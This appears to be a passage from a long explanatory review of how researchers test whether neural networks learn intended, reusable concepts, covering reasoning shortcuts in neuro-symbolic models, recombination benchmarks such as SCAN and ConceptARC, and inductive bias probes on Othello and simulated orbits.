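The clearest evidence for combining tasks comes from an experiment with three pairs of digits: 0 and 1, 0 and 2, and 1 and 3. A network trained only on the sums could read 0, 1, 2 and 3 correctly, or it could read them as 1, 0, 1 and 4 and still get every sum right. A network trained only on the products learns nothing about 2, because 2 appears only with 0 and zero times anything is zero. It could also swap 1 and 3. Only the intended reading gets all the sums and products right.

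Marconato, Vergari and colleagues trained networks on each task separately and then on both. The table shows the average F1 for the digits.

| Training task | DeepProbLog | Semantic Loss | Logic Tensor Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Multiplication | 37.6 | 76.1 | 78.1 |
| Both | 99.8 | 99.8 | 98.3 |

The errors closely match the theory. When trained on multiplication alone, the networks using the last two methods never recognised a 2, despite their fairly high scores.

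With the same numbers, a frozen test would apply a multiplication rule to the outputs of a network that learned the wrong map from addition. For 0 and 1, the product is still correct, 0. But the network maps 0 and 2 to 1 and 1, which gives 1 instead of 0, and it maps 1 and 3 to 0 and 4, which gives 0 instead of 3. Two of the three familiar pairs therefore reveal the error without any new images.

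### Real driving scenes

The researchers also trained DeepProbLog on BDD-OIA, a set of real driving scenes that people labeled with 21 yes-or-no concepts and four possible actions. The rules leave a lot of room for error. The researchers counted 280 combinations of concepts that lead to "stop", and these alone allow 280^280 maps, a number with 686 digits.

When trained only on actions, the network averaged an F1 of 71.4 for actions and 39.4 for concepts. Adding human concept labels raised the concept score to 60.5 but lowered the action score to 68.2. So the network could have learned much better concepts from these images, but they would not have improved its driving decisions. A developer who chose between the two versions by action score would have picked the one with the worse concepts.

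Only part of the shortfall from 100 comes from shortcuts. A network that learned its concepts directly from the labels still scored only 60.3, and for many scenes where the car could turn left, the annotators had not marked the concepts that would justify the turn. The best evidence of shortcuts is therefore the gap of about 21 points between training with and without concept labels.

These experiments compare concepts with human labels and establish that wrong maps are common. They do not show how much damage these maps cause when someone reuses the concepts.

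### Reuse after a sequence of tasks

Marconato, Bontempo and colleagues measured that damage in *Neuro-Symbolic Continual Learning* (2023). In continual learning, a model learns tasks one after another and must still perform the earlier ones. The researchers assumed that concepts keep their meaning from task to task, as "pedestrian" does in any weather, while the rules and the mix of examples may change.

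One benchmark used pictures of two solid objects, and the model had to decide whether the objects shared a colour, a shape, both or neither. Each of the five tasks had its own two colours and two shapes. In a simplified version, the first task has only grey and red objects, and the model learns both colours correctly. The second has only green and blue objects. Because a green object never appears beside a grey one, the model can treat green as grey and blue as red and still get full marks on both tasks. It would then judge a grey cube and a green cube to be the same colour.

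After training, the researchers tested the models on unseen combinations of the familiar objects. In a similar test with digits, models that had learned to add even digits and then odd digits had to add one of each. Without concept labels in training, accuracy on the new combinations was around 25% for objects and around 10% for digits. The models were still good at the original object tasks.

In these tests the rule stayed the same and the combinations were new, so the failures fit the pass condition well. They are slightly less clear-cut than the calculations, because real networks also make ordinary mistakes on new combinations. But a comparison with a third benchmark supports the researchers' explanation. They designed its sums to allow no shortcuts, and the same kind of model reached 81% concept accuracy on it without any concept labels, using an existing method that replays stored examples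 from earlier tasks.

That replay method did not solve the problem when shortcuts were possible. Even with some concept labels, its accuracy on new combinations stayed between 10% and 30%, because good concepts from one task deteriorated during the next. The researchers' own method, COOL, uses a few concept labels and also penalises the network when its concepts drift from earlier ones. It outperformed replay by about 40 percentage points on the digits and 60 on the objects. Labelling 1% of the training examples, about 30 per task for the digits and 12 for the objects, was enough for a large improvement.

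### Counting shortcuts before training

Ideally, we would know about a task's shortcuts before training a network on it. In 2024, Samuele Bortolotti and colleagues released rsbench, a collection of benchmark tasks for studying shortcuts. It comes with a tool, countrss, that estimates how many shortcuts a task allows.

Listing every map is impractical for all but the smallest tasks. Two yes-or-no concepts have 256 possible maps, three have about 17 million, and four have about 18 billion billion. Instead, countrss represents a map as a grid of zeros and ones that records which reported value each true concept value goes to. It combines the task's rules and the available data into one logical formula whose solutions are the maps that fit. Existing programs can estimate the number of solutions without listing them, with a known probability of being close. A developer can add a candidate task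 to the formula and see how far the estimate falls.

The estimate depends on the network processing the parts of its input separately. Otherwise, the formula is far too large for current programs to handle, so a low count gives no assurance about a network that processes its whole input together.

Takemura, Inoue and Nishino offer a check that answers a simpler question, whether the rules allow any shortcut at all. They also prove that deciding whether a task has no shortcuts is coNP-complete, so no method is likely to be fast on every task. Counting the shortcuts and finding the smallest repair are at least as hard.

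A developer can also check concepts without concept labels by training several networks on the same task until all of them do well, then comparing their concepts. If one network outputs "pedestrian" where another outputs "red light", at least one of them is wrong. Agreement is weaker evidence, since the networks may all have learned the same shortcut. Marconato and colleagues describe a method called bears that trains the networks to differ, and report that five to ten networks are enough in practice. The concepts on which the networks disagree need human labels or a distinguishing task.

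### What the tester has to know

All of the counts depend on knowing the true concepts and the rules. For the car, this means a complete list of what matters in a street scene, the combinations that occur in the data, and the correct action for each. If the list omits cyclists, the count won't include a network that treats cyclists as lamp posts. A frozen test requires only a correct rule and the right answers for the test scenes. But if the rule is wrong, the system may fail even when its concepts are good.

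The concept map also simplifies by assuming that the network treats all scenes with the same true values alike. A real detector may recognise pedestrians by day and miss them at night. The tester could add "night" to the list of concepts, but would have to think of it first. This is how the difficulty with grue arises in practice, since the equation is exact but covers only the differences that somebody has written down.

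A network can also give concepts intermediate probabilities. Shown a pedestrian, the car's network might report a red light with certainty and a pedestrian with a probability of 50%. The car would always stop under the original rule, but the emergency rule would give no definite answer. Marconato, Vergari and colleagues show that if two maps fit the training task, infinitely many mixtures of them may fit too. But the survey reports that for a broad class of systems, no mixture fits if the intended map is the only definite one that does. A perfectly trained network then has the intended concepts.

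A network can make few errors on a task but many more in the concepts it uses. According to the survey, Wang and colleagues analysed this in 2023 for systems that use one network to read k inputs. They assumed that when all k inputs have the same value, the rule gives a different answer for each value, as addition does for two 3s and two 4s. They proved that the error rate for concepts is then at most of the order of the k-th root of the error rate for answers. With two digits, a system that gets 1% of its sums wrong could misread something like 10% of its digits. If the rule gives the same answer for two repeated values, as two-bit parity does for 00 and 11, every answer can be right even when every concept is wrong.

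The consequences of a failed test depend on the kind of error. If the network has only swapped two concepts, an engineer needs just a few labelled examples to rename the outputs and can then reuse the concepts. If it has merged them, so that pedestrians and red lights produce the same output, renaming cannot recover the difference.

There is still no efficient way to invent distinguishing tasks automatically. The survey suggests generating many candidate rules and using countrss to see which ones remove the most shortcuts, but notes that this is slow and requires the true concepts, which are rarely available in real applications. The problem is even harder for models that also learn the rules, because a wrong rule can compensate for a wrong concept.

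## Familiar concepts in new combinations

New combinations are easy to list, while inventing a distinguishing task takes insight. Three shapes, three layouts and two kinds of outline give 18 combinations, and a tester can train a model on some of them and hold back the rest for testing. In such a recombination test, every part of each test item appeared in training, and only the combination is new.

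### Cubes, balls and corners

Suppose a network has to classify toys as cubes or not cubes. Its training pictures show red cubes, red balls and green balls, and the tester holds back the green cubes. The table compares the intended concept with two wrong ones that give the right answer on every training picture.

| Toy | In training? | Intended: "cube" | Wrong: "red cube" | Wrong: "has corners" |
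|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red cube | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Red ball | yes | no | no | no |
| Green ball | yes | no | no | no |
| Green cube | no | yes | no | yes |
| Green pyramid | no | no | no | yes |

The green cube can show that a network has learned "red cube" instead of "cube", because "red cube" depends on the colour paired with the shape. It can't show that a network has learned "has corners", because that concept gives the right answer for cubes and balls of any colour. A green pyramid could, since the network would mistake it for a cube, but a pyramid is a new shape rather than a new combination, and the "red cube" network would classify it correctly.

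Let s be a toy's true shape, c its colour, and f(s, c) the shape that the network reports. If training checks the reported shape directly, a well-trained network has f(s, c) = s for every pair in the training data. If f depends only on s, a network that reports a shape correctly in one colour will report it correctly in every colour, so new pairings of familiar shapes and colours can't produce an error. A recombination test therefore checks whether the reported shape changes with the colour.

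The exception is training that checks only a combined answer. Some of the digit networks described earlier misread both 0 and 6 in every pair, but got 0 + 6 right because the errors cancelled. A new pair, such as 0 and 1, would reveal the misreadings.

The training data can also be too narrow for a fair test. If a network has seen only red cubes and green balls, it can tell them apart equally well by shape or by color. Its answer to a green cube then shows which feature it relies on, not whether it can recombine the two.

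### Eighteen classes from eight parts

Lovering and Pavlick's tests are the clearest example of the design because they check separately for several properties that people usually expect of a reusable concept. They are called "unit tests", after the software practice of checking one required behaviour at a time. The images fell into 18 classes, each combining a layout (horizontal, vertical or ring), a shape (rectangle, oval or polygon) and a type of outline (clean or fuzzy). A "dax", for instance, was a horizontal arrangement of ovals with clean outlines. Two of the five networks tested came from CLIP, a system that learned to match pictures with captions, and a third had learned to classify photographs. The other two had no training before they saw the new images.

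The grounding test checks whether the features that define a class determine the name the network gives. Lovering and Pavlick drew 1,000 random sets of positions and sizes and rendered each set in all 18 classes, so two pictures could differ only in shape, for example. The networks named about 98% of the pictures correctly. In a harder version, each class usually appeared in its own colour during training. When 99% of the daxes in training had one colour, the three pretrained networks got about 75% right on pictures where colour was no longer a clue, against 5.6% for guessing. When every dax in training had the same colour, they chose the name by shape about half the time. As with the red cubes and green balls, the training data were consistent with naming by either shape or colour, so this result measures a bias towards shape.

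To test reuse across instances, Lovering and Pavlick trained a probe on three classes that differed only in layout and applied it to classes with other shapes and outlines. The probe was over 99% accurate on its training classes and around 75% accurate on the new ones, where guessing would give 33% for layout or shape and 50% for outline. A probe trained on 15 classes did better on the remaining three. A probe trained on "vertical" only with ovals apparently also learns something about ovals, and more varied examples reduce this.

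The probe was not trained on these combinations, but the networks may have been. The two networks without earlier training were trained on all 18 classes. Passing the test therefore shows that one way of reading "vertical" from a network works across combinations, which is a weaker result than the network correctly naming a combination absent from its training data.

The modularity test removes one concept from the activations and checks that the others remain. After layout is removed, a probe should no longer detect how a dax is arranged, but it should still detect ovals and clean outlines. Lovering and Pavlick set a pass mark of 75% for the remaining concepts, and all five networks largely met it. When the researchers used only three classes to work out what to remove, the removal sometimes damaged the other concepts too.

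The causal test uses the same removal but looks at the names the system gives. Once layout is removed, the system should confuse a dax with a "slup", which differs from it only in layout, but still distinguish a dax from a "blick", which has a different shape. All five networks failed. They still got the layout right far more often than chance, so the names must have depended on something other than the pattern that Lovering and Pavlick had removed. Repeating the removal lowered accuracy for every concept, including those it should have left intact.

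One possible explanation is that the network forms a separate pattern for each whole class and uses it to classify images. This would be compatible with reusable parts if the network built that pattern from the parts at an earlier stage. Lovering and Pavlick looked for signs of this layer by layer. The parts became readable before the whole classes did, and at most layers the accuracy for classes was close to what one would expect from combining the parts. But the mistakes on individual images did not match. A probe might classify an oval as a rectangle in an image that the classifier labeled correctly, and the two agreed well only at the final layer. This mismatch is inconclusive, since two classifiers with nearly random outputs will disagree even if they rely on the same poor information.

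The probes showed that information about layout, shape and outline was present in a form that generalises to new combinations. They did not show whether the networks used this information, and the causal test left that question open because the removal method erased only part of the information.

### "Jump twice"

In language, the standard early test was SCAN, which Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni published in 2018. It has about 20,000 commands, such as "walk left twice", each paired with the sequence of actions that carries it out. Lake and Baroni trained recurrent networks, which were then the usual design for language. When the test commands were a random sample, the networks got over 99% of new commands right. Lake and Baroni also trained networks on data that included "jump" only on its own, alongside the full range of commands for walking, running and looking. Those networks got only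 about 1% of commands such as "jump twice" right.

Holding back "turn left" in the same way reduced accuracy far less, to about 90%. The networks could recombine turning but not jumping, probably because they had practised the turning action in other commands, such as "walk left", but had produced the jumping action only in response to the single word "jump".

SCAN is no longer difficult. In 2022, Denny Zhou and colleagues got a general language model to score at least 99% on every version, using 14 worked examples and a prompt that had the model break each command into simpler ones. SCAN had been public for years, so the model may have seen some of it in training. Similar tests require agents to follow instructions that pair a familiar verb with a new object.

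It is hard to be sure that a combination of words is new to a model trained on much of the internet. Much recent work has therefore moved to invented visual puzzles, where each problem has its own rule and the solver must learn it from only a few examples.

### One concept in many settings

Odouard and Mitchell (2022) argue in *Evaluating Understanding on Conceptual Abstraction Benchmarks* that understanding a concept requires being able to use it in varied contexts. For example, chain-link fences, high prices and entrance exams are all barriers. A tester should therefore pick a concept and build many different problems around it, instead of drawing test problems from the same source as the training data. This requires more than strict recombination, because the concept may take a form that was not in the model's training data.

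One test of familiar concepts in new combinations used RAVEN, a set of computer-generated puzzles in the style of an IQ test. Each puzzle shows a three-by-three grid of figures with one missing, and the solver picks the missing figure from eight options. High scores on RAVEN had already proved misleading. The wrong options were altered copies of the right one, so a network could find the answer by choosing the option with the most common features, and networks that saw only the options scored over 90%.

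Odouard and Mitchell chose two networks that could not use this trick because they scored each option separately. They then wrote new problems by hand for two concepts covered in both networks' training.

| Network | Ordinary RAVEN test | Sameness (210 new problems) | Progression (80 new problems) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MRNet | 73% | 49% | 44% |
| SCL | 89% | 62% | 68% |

Both networks solved a sample problem in which the colour stayed constant along each row, but failed one in which the inner figure always had the same shape as the outer figure. A person would probably call both "sameness". Odouard and Mitchell believed their new problems would be easy for people but had not yet tested this, so some of the drop in performance could be because the new problems were harder.

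Arseny Moskvichev joined them to build a larger test on this principle, which they presented in *The ConceptARC Benchmark* (2023). It uses the format of the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of puzzles that the AI researcher François Chollet published in 2019. Each ARC puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, with the second grid a transformed version of the first. The solver has to work out the rule and draw the result for a new grid. ConceptARC has ten tasks for each of 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside" and "same and different". Each task has three test grids, which makes 480 problems in total.

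The problems were meant to be easy for people. *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (2023) reports original scores of 91% for people, 52% for the program that had won an earlier ARC competition, and 25% for GPT-4. Two years later, OpenAI's o3 scored 77%, slightly more than the 73% people scored on their first attempt.

### Right answers from unintended rules

Beating people on problems built around "top and bottom" would suggest that a model has that concept. Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, checked this by having models state the rule they were applying as well as draw the answer. They then judged by hand whether each rule used the intended idea, used another idea that fitted the examples, or did not fit the examples.

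The models received the grids as text, with a digit from 0 to 9 for each colour. One task was to return the colour in the middle of a row. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 proposed finding the least frequent numbers, sorting them and returning the second smallest. This rule fitted all the examples and gave the right answer on the test grid, although it ignored position. Other rules depended on one colour having a higher number than another, which was a coincidence of the encoding.

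About 27% of o3's correct answers came with an unintended or incorrect rule. The figure was about the same for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, about 19% for Claude Sonnet 4, and about 7% for people. The human figure is less certain than it looks, because for roughly another 19% of people's correct answers, the rule was missing or too unclear to classify. If all of those answers had relied on unintended or incorrect rules, the human figure would have been close to o3's.

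A model's stated rule might also differ from whatever produced its answer. Beger and colleagues found that rule and answer agreed in more than 90% of cases, including wrong answers, which makes the rules reasonable evidence but does not prove that the models used them. The annotators' judgements of the rules were fairly reliable, with pairs of annotators agreeing on about 85% of a sample. The models were less consistent, and when each tried the same 48 problems three times, its three rules for a problem fell into the same category only a little over half the time.

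A model can use an unintended rule and still have the right concept. In one task about containment, Gemini checked whether the background next to a cell was connected to the edge of the grid. Beger and colleagues count this as a substitute for the concept of being inside something, but for a closed outline the check correctly separates inside from outside. A rule that describes the same distinction differently will rightly pass every test, because for reuse it only matters whether the rule and the intended concept ever give different answers.

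A rule that misses the intended concept can still pass every available test. In a task about stacked shapes, the solver had to find the one at the bottom of the pile. Claude Sonnet 4 picked the colour that filled the smallest share of its bounding box, the smallest rectangle that encloses it. Shapes lower in the pile have more of their area covered, so the rule worked on all the examples, and Beger and colleagues note that it would also have worked on every other test grid for that task. The rule could fail on a pile with a sparse shape on top, such as a thin cross.

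With pictures instead of text, the scores had the opposite fault. For o3 with a programming tool, 40% of the rules were as intended but only 29% of the answers were correct, and for Gemini the figures were 24% and 6%. The models often misjudged the size of the grid or put objects slightly out of place. Someone who looked only at the answers would have concluded that the models lacked concepts that they could in fact describe. (PotARCin, a 2026 benchmark from three of the same researchers, evaluates several aspects of how models acquire such rules.)

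A simple recombination test for rules that depend on the digits is to keep the puzzle and change the code. Beger and colleagues replaced each digit with a symbol such as "&" or "#" and gave the puzzles to OpenAI's GPT-5.2. Its average score over two runs fell from 79% to 65% on the original ARC puzzles and from 23% to 15% on the harder ARC-AGI-2. They conclude that the model had adapted too closely to the numerical code, but grids of punctuation may also be harder for a language model to read and copy. Asking the model to copy such grids unchanged would help separate the two explanations.

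### A hundred tasks for each concept

When a task has only three test grids, a model can easily pass by using a rule about bounding boxes instead of the intended concept. In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) wrote a program that generates new tasks by combining a layout of objects, a selector that picks some of them, and an action to perform on those. For example, a yellow frame surrounded by red dots, the selector "inside the frame" and the action "turn green" make a task about inside and outside. Changing the selector to "above the frame" makes it a task about above and below.

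They used the program to make ConceptARC-100, which has 100 tasks for each of the 16 concepts, or 1,600 in all. Each task has three examples and ten test grids. The researchers reviewed every task by hand and repaired the 6.2% that were inconsistent or ambiguous. An independent annotator identified the intended concept behind each task 96.75% of the time, so the concepts are recognisable to people.

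The study tested eight language models, all open-weight, which means anyone can download them. The best, Qwen3.5-27B, solved 63.5% of the test grids on average, ahead of Gemma-4-31B with 58.0% and GPT-OSS-120B with 45.4%. Qwen3.5-27B did well on "centre" (83%) and "above and below" (73%), but poorly on "order" (40%), "same and different" (36%) and "count" (33%). The score for "count" may be low partly because the solver often had to show the count as coloured stripes drawn over the original grid.

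Qwen3.5-27B solved at least one test grid in 93% of the tasks but all ten in only 23%. If it could apply each task's rule either to every grid or to none, it would have solved all ten in about 63% of the tasks. If every grid had the same independent chance of being solved, it would have done so in about 1%. The actual 23% lies between these two figures, and the model solved some but not all of the grids in 70% of the tasks.

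A wrong rule that agrees with the intended one on some grids would produce partial success, but so can occasional mistakes in applying the right rule. A model that has the right rule but gets 5% of its grids wrong would get all ten right only 60% of the time. Unlike Beger and colleagues, Mondorf and colleagues did not judge the stated rules, so we can't tell from their scores how much of the inconsistency comes from wrong concepts.

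They instead recorded the models' internal activations for each task at the end of the third example, when the model should have had enough information to find the rule. They then measured how often the activations for two tasks with the same label were closer together than those for two tasks with different labels, where chance is 50%. In the middle layers of Qwen3.5-27B, where the scores for actions peaked, tasks with the same action were closer 73.4% of the time. The score was 64.5% for the intended concept, 62.5% for the layout and 57.7% for the selector. For example, tasks that move objects tended to have similar activations whether the objects were inside a frame or above one.

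Visual similarity alone did not explain this grouping. When Mondorf and colleagues compared only tasks whose grids looked much alike, the score for actions dropped only slightly, to 71.6%. They found the same pattern in a small vision model they had trained on the tasks themselves.

So the model organises the tasks differently from how the designers intended, but it may still have their concepts. "Inside" determines which objects to change, and a model can use that distinction even if the change itself affects its activations more. Eight of the 16 concepts, including "copy" and "count", are also operations, so the concept and action labels overlap. The finding is a correlation, as Mondorf and colleagues acknowledge. They have not yet altered these activations to see whether the answers change, which the causal test with daxes tried to do.

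### Size, variety and combined operations

Larger models did better within each family. GPT-OSS-120B scored 45%, compared with 28% for the 20-billion-parameter version, and Qwen3.5-27B scored almost twice as high as the 9-billion-parameter version. But size mattered less than model generation. Qwen3-32B, which is older and slightly larger than Qwen3.5-27B, scored only 10.5%.

The small vision model, VARC, did much better with more examples. It has about 18 million parameters and learned only from the three examples that came with each task. It solved 18% of the test grids, and all ten grids in 2% of the tasks. When Mondorf and colleagues gave it 24 examples per task, it solved 77% of the grids, and all ten in 58% of the tasks. Many rules fit three examples, and each further example eliminates some of them. Comparing the 24-example results with those of the language models would be unfair,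 since the language models had only three examples. VARC also still had to learn each task's rule from that task's own examples, so the result does not show that it could combine operations from different tasks.

*BDH-CQ* (Engdahl, Kosowski and colleagues, 2026) tests combination more directly. In this study, the company Pathway tested its own 150-million-parameter model, which learns each puzzle's rule from the examples without further training. The researchers put a small coloured pattern in the corner of a grid. In some puzzles the model had to reflect the pattern, rotate it or swap two of its colours, and in others it also had to move the result to a marked spot.

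| Operation | Alone | Combined with a move |
|---|---|---|
| Move | 72 of 72 | – |
| Rotate | 72 of 72 | 72 of 72 |
| Reflect | 72 of 72 | 47 of 72 |
| Swap two colours | 26 of 72 | 0 of 72 |

The model had mastered reflection and movement separately but often failed to combine them, and its success depended on how the pattern's colours were arranged. Its concept of reflection therefore seems to depend on the operations and patterns it appears with. The zero score for colour swaps is weak evidence about combination, because the model had not reliably learned to swap colours. The examples in each puzzle also showed the combined operation, and the company has kept most of the training recipe secret, so nobody outside it can say how new these combinations were.

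Engdahl and colleagues also tested familiar operations on larger puzzles. After examples with two to four bars, the model could sort up to five bars by height almost perfectly, but it solved only 1 of 24 puzzles with eight. Most of the failed outputs had the wrong grid dimensions, so part of the difficulty was constructing the answer rather than knowing which bar was taller. Including one example with eight bars raised the score on a matched set from 0 to 13 out of 24. For frames nested five deep, one example at that depth raised the score from 19 to 24.

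Across these experiments, variety helps more reliably than size alone. It helped VARC and the probes that read "vertical" from images, and it probably explains why "turn left" was so much easier than "jump". But all of this evidence comes from small artificial worlds, where the researchers know what the parts are. With ordinary photographs or text, it is much harder to tell which combinations were in a large model's training data.

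### Closed models on the same kind of puzzle

The strongest models, which are not open-weight, score much higher on ARC puzzles. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 97.5% on the original ARC puzzles and 90.4% on ARC-AGI-2. GPT-5.2 had scored about 23% on the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles at a medium effort setting.

Open models have also come close when they work inside a larger system. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system in which several copies of an open Qwen model write and test programs to solve a puzzle, and a further step revises the answers. The system scored 87.2% on the public ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard. The models tested on ConceptARC-100 could reason before they answered, but they did not work inside a system like this, so their scores may understate what the same kind of model can do with such support.

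ARC-AGI-3 replaces the grids with small games that have no instructions, so the player has to discover both the rules and the goal. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard set-up and 99.9% with one that preserved its earlier reasoning between moves, according to *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, a September 2026 post from ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests. The gap is similar for newer models. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, gives 70.3% and 100% for GPT-6.2 Astra, and 49.8% and 97.5% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest score with the standard set-up, at 81.2%. A failure in the standard set-up is poor evidence that a model lacks a concept, because the same model may succeed when its earlier reasoning is preserved.

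These results are strong evidence that current models can combine familiar ideas in new ways. But the scores measure only how many grids the models got right or, in the games, which levels they completed and in how few actions. They do not show which rules the models relied on. To judge that for o3, Beger and colleagues had to read the rules it stated. This may be easier with the newest models. ARC Prize observed that GPT-6 Astra wrote down each game's mechanics as logical rules in its own shorthand. A tester could compare these with the rules that the game's designers intended.

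## Reuse after further training

When engineers fine-tune a network on the new task, a good score may mean only that the training corrected a wrong concept, added a new one, or taught the later layers to compensate for the error.

### An output layer that undoes a swap

Suppose the driving network reports every pedestrian as a red light and every red light as a pedestrian. Engineers replace its written rule with a small trainable layer and fine-tune only that layer on the emergency task, in which the car should stop only for pedestrians.

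| Scene | Network reports | Correct decision | Written emergency rule | Trained layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty road | neither | go | go | go |
| Red light only | pedestrian | go | stop | go |
| Pedestrian only | red light | stop | go | stop |
| Both | both | stop | stop | stop |

The written rule depends on the "pedestrian" output, so it gets the two middle scenes wrong. The trained layer does not use the outputs' names. It learns to stop the car when the "red light" output comes on, so the car passes the test with the swap still in place.

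The pass condition for frozen concepts was β_t(α(g)) = β_t(g) for every tested scene g. With a trainable output layer, it is enough that the layer can learn some function ω for which

ω(α(g)) = β_t(g) for every g.

A flexible output layer can learn the right answers unless the rest of the network gives it the same values for two scenes that need different answers. Refitting the output layer can therefore expose merged concepts, but not swapped ones. If engineers train the whole network, they may miss even merged concepts, because the network can learn to tell pedestrians from red lights during the test.

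*Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* (Bortolotti, Marconato et al., 2025) treats such a swap as harmless in models that learn their own output layer. It defines a model as having the intended concepts if the model's concepts match the true ones after reordering and relabelling, and if the output layer undoes both changes. The car's decisions would all be right, but the error would return if someone later attached a written rule.

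Theory does not settle how often fine-tuning creates new concepts. *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning* (2026) analyses a simple model in which fine-tuning can adjust existing features but cannot add new ones. *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (2026) proves that a different small network can learn a new feature while keeping its old ones intact. In *Reuse or Relearn?*, Turkoglu, Marsocci and colleagues (2026) compared the weights of real networks before and after fine-tuning. Models for satellite and other Earth observation data changed far more than general image models such as CLIP, so the Earth observation models' good scores may owe less to what they had learned before fine-tuning.

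### The inductive bias probe

One way around the problem is to give the network so little new data that it has to rely on what it already learned. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) built a test on this idea in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* They call it an inductive bias probe, although it fine-tunes the network rather than reading its activations.

In the simplest example, something moves along a line. MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* compares it to a frog on a row of lily pads that calls out each move as left, right or stay. A network learns to predict the next call from the previous ones. The test then checks whether the network has learned to track which pad the frog is on.

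1. The tester chooses a world model, which consists of a set of states and a function φ that assigns a state to each input. Here, φ gives the pad on which a sequence of calls ends.
2. The tester gives each pad a random label, 0 or 1, and draws 100 sequences with the labels of their final pads.
3. A copy of the network trains on those 100 examples.
4. The tester records the copy's answers for new sequences.
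5. The tester repeats this with new labels and a fresh copy, 100 times in all.

If the frog starts on the first pad, "right, right, left" and "stay, right" both end on the second. A network that keeps track of pads should give these two sequences the same answer in every round, whatever the labels were. The test measures which inputs the network treats alike, not its accuracy, because 100 examples may leave more than one acceptable answer for a new sequence.

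Let m_D be the network after training on dataset D, and let X and X′ be two random inputs. The two measures are:

- respecting state: R-IB = P(m_D(X) = m_D(X′) | φ(X) = φ(X′));
- distinguishing state: D-IB = 1 − P(m_D(X) = m_D(X′) | φ(X) ≠ φ(X′)).

A network that outputs 1 for every input has a perfect R-IB but a D-IB of zero. With random labels, even a perfect learner will produce the same output for two different pads about half the time. Vafa and colleagues therefore rescale both measures so that 0 means uninformative and 1 means perfect.

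For tasks with numerical answers, they measure how well the network's answer for one input predicts its answer for another:

I(x, x′) = −min_h E_D[ℓ(h(m_D(x)), m_D(x′))].

Here ℓ measures error, and h is a function, chosen from a fixed family, that predicts one answer from the other. They calculate the same quantity, I*, for an "oracle", a simple learner that receives the true state directly. The final score averages I over pairs of inputs with similar values of I*. If the network generalises as the oracle does, the two quantities match and their graph is a diagonal line.

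### Frogs and Othello boards

Vafa and colleagues applied the probe to five network designs trained on the frog's moves or on the board game Othello, where the state is the position of all the discs. The networks' top predictions were legal moves more than 99% of the time. The table gives the probe scores for the transformer, which underlies most language models, and the older LSTM. It compares networks that had learned to predict moves with networks that started the probe from random weights.

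| Network | Frog, R-IB | Frog, D-IB | Othello, R-IB | Othello, D-IB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, random start | 0.27 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Transformer, trained on moves | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| LSTM, random start | 0.46 | 0.72 | 0.44 | 0.68 |
| LSTM, trained on moves | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.61 |

These frog scores are for five pads, and the networks did better with fewer. In Othello, training on moves lowered D-IB for all five designs, so the trained networks were worse than the untrained ones at telling different boards apart.

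The networks seem to have grouped boards by which moves are legal. For pairs of different boards with the same legal moves, the transformer's D-IB was 0.46, compared with 0.63 for pairs with different legal moves. The other four designs showed the same pattern. When Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned networks to reproduce the whole board, the predicted boards often had wrong squares but the right set of legal moves. Grouping boards by their legal moves fits the training task, but it is the wrong concept. It can't be the whole explanation, though, because the score for pairs with different legal moves was also well below 1.

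Vafa and colleagues then fine-tuned the networks to answer three questions about the board, such as which colour has more discs. They report that networks with better probe scores did better on these tasks, with correlations of 0.46 to 0.97 between performance and a combined score, R-IB / (1 − D-IB), but they omit the signs of the correlations. Recalculating them from the published scores of all ten networks, five trained and five untrained, gives the same sizes but the opposite direction, so networks with higher combined scores did worse. One untrained network with a D-IB of 0.99 strongly influences this result, but the direction is the same without it. Higher R-IB alone is associated with better accuracy, with correlations of 0.53 to 0.77. The claim that the probe predicts later transfer is therefore true for only one of its two measures.

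### Orbits without gravity

For the best-known use of the probe, Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on 10 million simulated solar systems. The model received the positions of a star and its planets at regular intervals and had to predict the next positions. On new systems, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in position.

In Newtonian mechanics, the state consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities, which determine the next position. The researchers fine-tuned copies of the network on 100 small datasets, each labelled with a different linear function of the state. The copies often gave similar answers for orbits in very different states, and different answers for orbits in similar states.

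They also tested one particular function of the state, the force of gravity between a planet and its star:

F = G m₁m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses, r is the distance and G is a constant. They fine-tuned the network on the forces at 1% of the points in the orbits of our own eight planets, and its predictions for the other points were poor. In a larger test, they fine-tuned it on the strength of the force in thousands of systems, then used a program to search for a formula that matched its predictions. The program found a different formula for each of five samples. In one, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which does not depend on distance at all. When a simple nearest-neighbour method received the true state instead, the same search recovered Newton's law all five times.

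The comparison favours the nearest-neighbour method, which was given the masses. In these simulations, a planet's own mass has almost no effect on its path, so no network could infer it from positions alone. Vafa and colleagues partly allowed for this by including two force values from each test system in the fine-tuning data, which left only the distance to vary. They also repeated the experiment with pairs of bodies of similar mass, whose motion does reveal the masses, but the resulting formula, m₁/eʳ, was still wrong.

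### Kepler or Newton

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) blame the training set-up. Vafa and colleagues had divided each axis into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a separate symbol, so the network had to learn which bins were neighbours. It learned this only roughly, and a circular orbit appeared in its internal map as four blurred clusters.

Liu and colleagues made three changes. They gave the network exact coordinates and added noise to past positions during training so that small errors would not compound. They varied how many past positions the network could use, because in Newtonian mechanics the last two are enough to determine the next.

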